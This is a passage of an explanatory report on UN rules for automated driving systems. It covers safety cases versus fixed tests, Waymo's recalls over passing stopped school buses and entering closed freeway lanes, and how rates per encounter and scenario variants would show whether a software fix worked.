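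The draft GTR's general standard also referred to a human driver. In its comments on the draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers and suppliers, quotes a requirement to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Unlike Regulation No. 157, the draft did not define this driver with reaction times or braking rates.

Draft guidance from July 2026 leaves the definition to the manufacturer. According to the summary in *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies the concept, and no single approach is presumed better. The same source includes a British proposal from May that mentions approaches based on a reference driver and approaches based on behaviour. One company could therefore use a model like the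 one in Regulation No. 157, while another could choose a different standard and reach a different conclusion about the same cut-in.

The main evidence is the safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. It has to show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. For the left turn from a side road, part of a safety case might look like this:

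- **Claim:** The car turns only when the true gap is at least 6.0 s.
- **Argument:** Distance errors stay within 1.5 m and speed errors within 0.5 m/s, and the planner uses the shortest gap these errors allow.
- **Evidence:** Road measurements in rain and at night support both limits. In repeated simulations, with the approaching car placed at every metre from 80 to 110 m, the car never turned into a shorter gap.

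An assessor could then ask how often the software misses the approaching car altogether, or why the tests used only one approach speed.

The manufacturer chooses the figures in this example. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists the main parts of the draft GTR: general driving requirements, interactions with users, manufacturers' duties, test environments, the safety case and monitoring after deployment. Neither this outline nor the Alliance's objections mention a maximum perception error, a fixed catalogue of scenarios or required steps for varying their parameters. They also don't describe a numerical test of consistency, such as a limit on how much a plan may change when an object moves by half a metre.

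The provision closest to a limit on perception errors requires that the car's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that this is absolute and leaves no room for blocked sensors or unpredictable behaviour by others. Read literally, it would prohibit any collision the car caused through a perception error, however small or rare the error, but it would not specify which errors to test.

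The draft has more detailed requirements for simulation. Testing must combine simulation, test tracks and real roads, and Sidley reports that manufacturers must understand the limitations of their simulation tools. Authorities can examine the evidence and demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. The Alliance complains that the provisions even cover the qualifications of individual staff. CCTest's results support some scrutiny, because a manufacturer that ran each configuration only once might have recorded InterFuser's safe merge and missed the collisions.

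In a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for how an authority should assess them, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. It asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section.

### A safety case or fixed pass marks?

Fixed tests cover only the situations their designers thought of, and developers can tune a car to pass them. A safety case can cover a particular car's sensors, roads and weaknesses. This matters for perception errors, since a test designed around lidar may miss the typical faults of a camera-only system. The European Union says it requires safety documentation in its own rules, published on EUR-Lex, because automated driving is complex. The documentation supplements performance requirements and tests.

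The UN texts rely more on documentation. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March 2026 that the texts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests.

The Alliance mainly objects that nobody can measure whether a car drives as well as a competent and careful human. US law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need to know whether they comply. The Alliance also argues that rules about a company's processes do not set a minimum level of safety, and that the draft does not define how much validation is sufficient. It supported adopting the GTR but asks for measurable criteria based on scenarios.

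The Alliance's own proposals are not entirely consistent, because it would replace the ban on causing collisions with a standard of unreasonable risk, which is at least as hard to measure. But the point about a minimum level is strong. Two companies could present equally well-organised safety cases after testing very different ranges of gaps and perception errors, and an authority would have no common result to compare.

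A short list of fixed tests could set that minimum without replacing the safety case. An authority could calculate the critical gap for a standard junction, vary it in small steps, add specified position and speed errors, and require the car to avoid a collision whenever either waiting or going was safe. It would have to keep some values secret so that developers could not tune their cars to them. The calculation would also need a fixed braking standard, or, like CCTest, it would be lenient towards cars that brake late.

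End-to-end models make it harder to choose which scenario variants a car must handle. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, Japan warned in October 2026 that these models' decisions are difficult to trace and reproduce. A safety case for such a model cannot rely as much on explaining how the software works, so it needs more evidence from tests. Japan proposed identifying the problems before deciding whether these models need their own requirements.

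### When and where the rules apply

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, although UN News reported in June that the rules would probably take effect in about a month. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object. Countries that reject it will not have to apply it. The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and two classes of light four-wheeled vehicle.

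GTR No. 26 does not bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA, each country in the agreement is expected to begin adopting some or all of it into national law, and must explain why in writing if it decides it can't. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative said the country is preparing national rules based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) expect Canada to update its vehicle safety standards in the coming years.

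In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. Possible topics include safety cases and advanced test methods. Until the country has binding standards, regulators will do much of their scrutiny after deployment, including through recalls.

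## Waymo's recalls over school buses and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeated two kinds of mistake after software updates meant to prevent them. They drove past stopped school buses in 2025, and NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified came after the update. They also entered closed freeway lanes in the spring of 2026 and again that autumn. The public filing for a software recall describes the fix but doesn't have to show that it works in every variant of the situation. It is hard to tell whether the updates made the mistakes rarer, because the public record doesn't include how often the cars encountered a stopped bus or a closed lane.

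### Cars that stopped for a bus and then moved off

A stopped American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, called a stop arm, while children get on or off. Many buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar at the front that keeps children from walking too close to the bumper.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A driverless Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along its left side, passing both of the bus's arms while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

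NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo completed, attributes the problem to a change in how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The change came in a release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

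Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. The updated software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm. As with the towed pickup in Phoenix, Waymo completed the update before filing the recall. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of no related collisions and 12 related citations, all from between 25 September and 14 November.

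The school districts' counts are higher. Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passings in Austin since the start of the school year, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025), and *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports six in Atlanta. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) places all 19 Austin cases after the update, but this can't be right, because CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* dates only five to November and another to 1 December.

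Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its update was sufficient and refused to suspend service around Austin's schools. The school district disagreed and, in a letter quoted by GovTech, described a car that passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

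The best-documented incident after the fix happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The table compares it with the Atlanta incident, using the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

| | Atlanta, September 2025 | Austin, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo car's approach | From a side street, on the bus's right | From the opposite direction |
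| Road | Side street meeting the bus's road | Undivided, two through-lanes each way and a turn lane |
| Signals | Red lights, stop arm, crossing control arm | Red lights, two stop arms |
| Students | Getting off | Getting on |
| Other traffic | Not described | Five other vehicles also passed the bus |
| Remote staff | Not mentioned | An agent gave the car a wrong answer |
| First response | Stopped | Stopped |

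In Austin, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" By the time an agent in Michigan answered "No", four other vehicles had passed the bus. The Waymo car then drove past with the bus's stop arms still out, and a fifth vehicle followed it. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

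The November fix may have had no bearing on this incident. It instructs the car to stay stopped for a bus with active signals, but the agent had just answered that the bus had none. That wrong answer acted like a perception error, though it came from outside the car.

A planner could treat such an answer as one more uncertain observation. Suppose the car's sensors put the probability of active signals at 90%, and the agent gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability is still

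(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 16%

If passing an active bus has a penalty of 100 and waiting has a penalty of 1, the expected penalty for going is 16, so the car should wait or ask again. Waymo hasn't published how its software weighs an agent's answer against the car's sensor data. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the criteria the car and its remote staff use to decide whether to proceed.

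On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate, and opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### Back into closed freeway lanes

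In June 2026, Waymo issued recall 26E-035 because its cars had driven into closed sections of freeway. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars identify closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. A separate recall in May, 26E-026, concerned cars that detected deep water on faster roads and slowed down but didn't stop.

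Waymo says that its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs. In the Bay Area, it says, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026) recalled that the lanes were merging as the car approached, which would have given the car other vehicles to avoid.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the fleet four days later.

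Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the next recall filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three more cars then entered lanes closed off with cones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the date as 9 November.

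California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV referred to three cars that had entered a closure on Highway 101 and one that had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets too.

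Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives the DMV's date for the three-car entry as 5 November, the day before the update. The conflicting dates may refer to two separate events, or one may be wrong. If there was only one event, on 5 November, it isn't evidence against the update. Either way, the June remedy had been on every car for months.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Some reports gave the June figure of 3,871 instead. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It had no final remedy, so the cars stayed off freeways. Waymo filed a second recall the same day for cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals.

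### Perception, decision, partial fix or more exposure?

Waymo says its cars entered closed freeway lanes in Phoenix because they did not recognise the closure signs. In the original school-bus defect, the cars slowed or stopped for the bus and then moved off, which points to a wrong decision rather than a missed signal. In its filing, Waymo attributes that decision to a prediction. The cars that slowed for floodwater and then drove into it made a similar kind of mistake. For the Bay Area entries, the filing's use of "and/or" leaves it unclear how much perception and decision errors each contributed.

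There is good evidence that the fixes covered only some variants. The school-bus update removed one reason for moving off, but a wrong answer from a remote agent could still cause a car to do so. The defect may also not have caused all the passings, because Waymo found it while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing buses, so some cars had presumably passed buses before the August release. On freeways, cars with the June remedy kept entering closed lanes, though it isn't known whether those closures looked different from the earlier ones. The remedy may have reduced such entries at all types of closure without eliminating them at any. A later release may also have undone part of the improvement, since the school-bus defect itself arrived in a routine update.

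The amount of driving and the reporting of incidents almost certainly increased as well. Waymo's recalls covered 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and 4,488 a year later, although the first figure left out sixth-generation cars. NHTSA's information request also required Waymo to list incidents that nobody had complained about. More driving and reporting could explain a higher count, but not why a car with the fix passed a school bus at all. The record therefore supports the conclusion that the original school-bus fault was a wrong decision and that the fix was incomplete in both cases, but it doesn't show whether there was a modest improvement or none.

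### Why a majority after the fix proves little

NHTSA has said that "a majority" of the school-bus incidents in its earlier investigation came after 17 November 2025, but the total is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. At least 13 of the 19 Austin cases happened before November. If NHTSA counted those 13, a majority would require at least 14 incidents after the update, for a total of at least 27.

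A majority of the passings could have come after the fix simply because that period was longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 36 school weeks followed before the query opened. At a constant weekly rate, 80% of the passings would have come after the fix. If only just over half did, the weekly rate fell by about three quarters, and if 95% did, it rose almost fivefold. A majority is therefore consistent with a weekly rate that fell, stayed the same or rose.

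An encounter is one instance of a Waymo car coming upon a stopped school bus that it has to wait for. Counting weeks is a poor substitute for counting encounters, because the number of cars and their routes changed. The next table uses invented figures to show what a proper comparison would need.

| Approach | Before: passings / encounters | Rate per 10,000 | After: passings / encounters | Rate per 10,000 |
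|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the bus's road | 9 / 57,000 | 1.6 | 12 / 228,000 | 0.5 |
| From a side street | 3 / 3,000 | 10 | 12 / 12,000 | 10 |
| All | 12 / 60,000 | 2.0 | 24 / 240,000 | 1.0 |

After the fix, the number of passings doubles but the overall rate per encounter halves, even though the fix did nothing for cars coming from side streets. Judging a fix therefore requires the number of encounters for each variant of the scenario as well as the total.

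In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, but no answer is public. Bus cameras can't provide this number if they capture only the vehicles that fail to stop. The new UN rules require monitoring after deployment, which would be far more informative if it also counted encounters.

Waymo's strongest recent evidence is that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. But some passings never lead to a citation, including the first one Waymo linked to the defect, and schools closed for the summer. Even if every passing were reported, Waymo would need about 15,000 encounters without one to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 2 per 10,000. Showing that the side-street rate is below 10 per 10,000 would take 3,000 side-street encounters without a passing, or about 60,000 encounters in total if 5% are from side streets.

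Twelve of the 13 freeway entries in the June filing happened on two days. If several cars misread the same closure, that is evidence of one difficult scene rather than several independent failures, so a useful record would count closures as well as cars.

Keeping cars away from closures also reduces how often they enter closed lanes, without making the software any better at handling closures. With Waymo off the freeways, the number of entries should fall to zero whether or not the cars can now recognise a row of cones.

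None of this contradicts Waymo's claim, cited by Rivers, that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A fleet can have a very good crash record and still mishandle a situation it seldom encounters, especially if the mistake rarely causes a collision. Human drivers aren't perfect here either, as the five other vehicles in Austin showed. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't give those rates. A fair comparison would count illegal passes per school bus encounter for Waymo's cars and human drivers on the same roads.

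### Testing a fix before the next bus

Waymo says that it successfully validated the November update, but not how. One way would be to start with the recorded failures and change one feature at a time, as in Fail2Drive's paired routes. A basic set for the school bus might combine:

- three approaches: from behind, from the opposite direction and from a side street
- two road widths
- three signal states: lights only, lights and stop arm, and a stop arm that is just retracting
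- two kinds of traffic: other vehicles waiting, or other vehicles passing the bus
- three remote answers: none, right or wrong

That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 108 scenario variants, and the tester would run each one several times with both the old and the new software. The old version should reproduce the known failures. If it doesn't, the simulation is probably missing whatever caused them, and a run without failures in the new version is only weak evidence that it fixes them.

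The car should wait in all 108 variants until the bus has turned off its signals. A car that never moves near a bus would pass all of these, so the tester also needs scenes in which the car should go. Examples are a school bus parked with its lights off, or a city bus that the car is blocking, which is the case Waymo built the original feature for. The equivalent freeway scene has a row of cones left on the shoulder with every lane open, and the car should pass them without braking hard.
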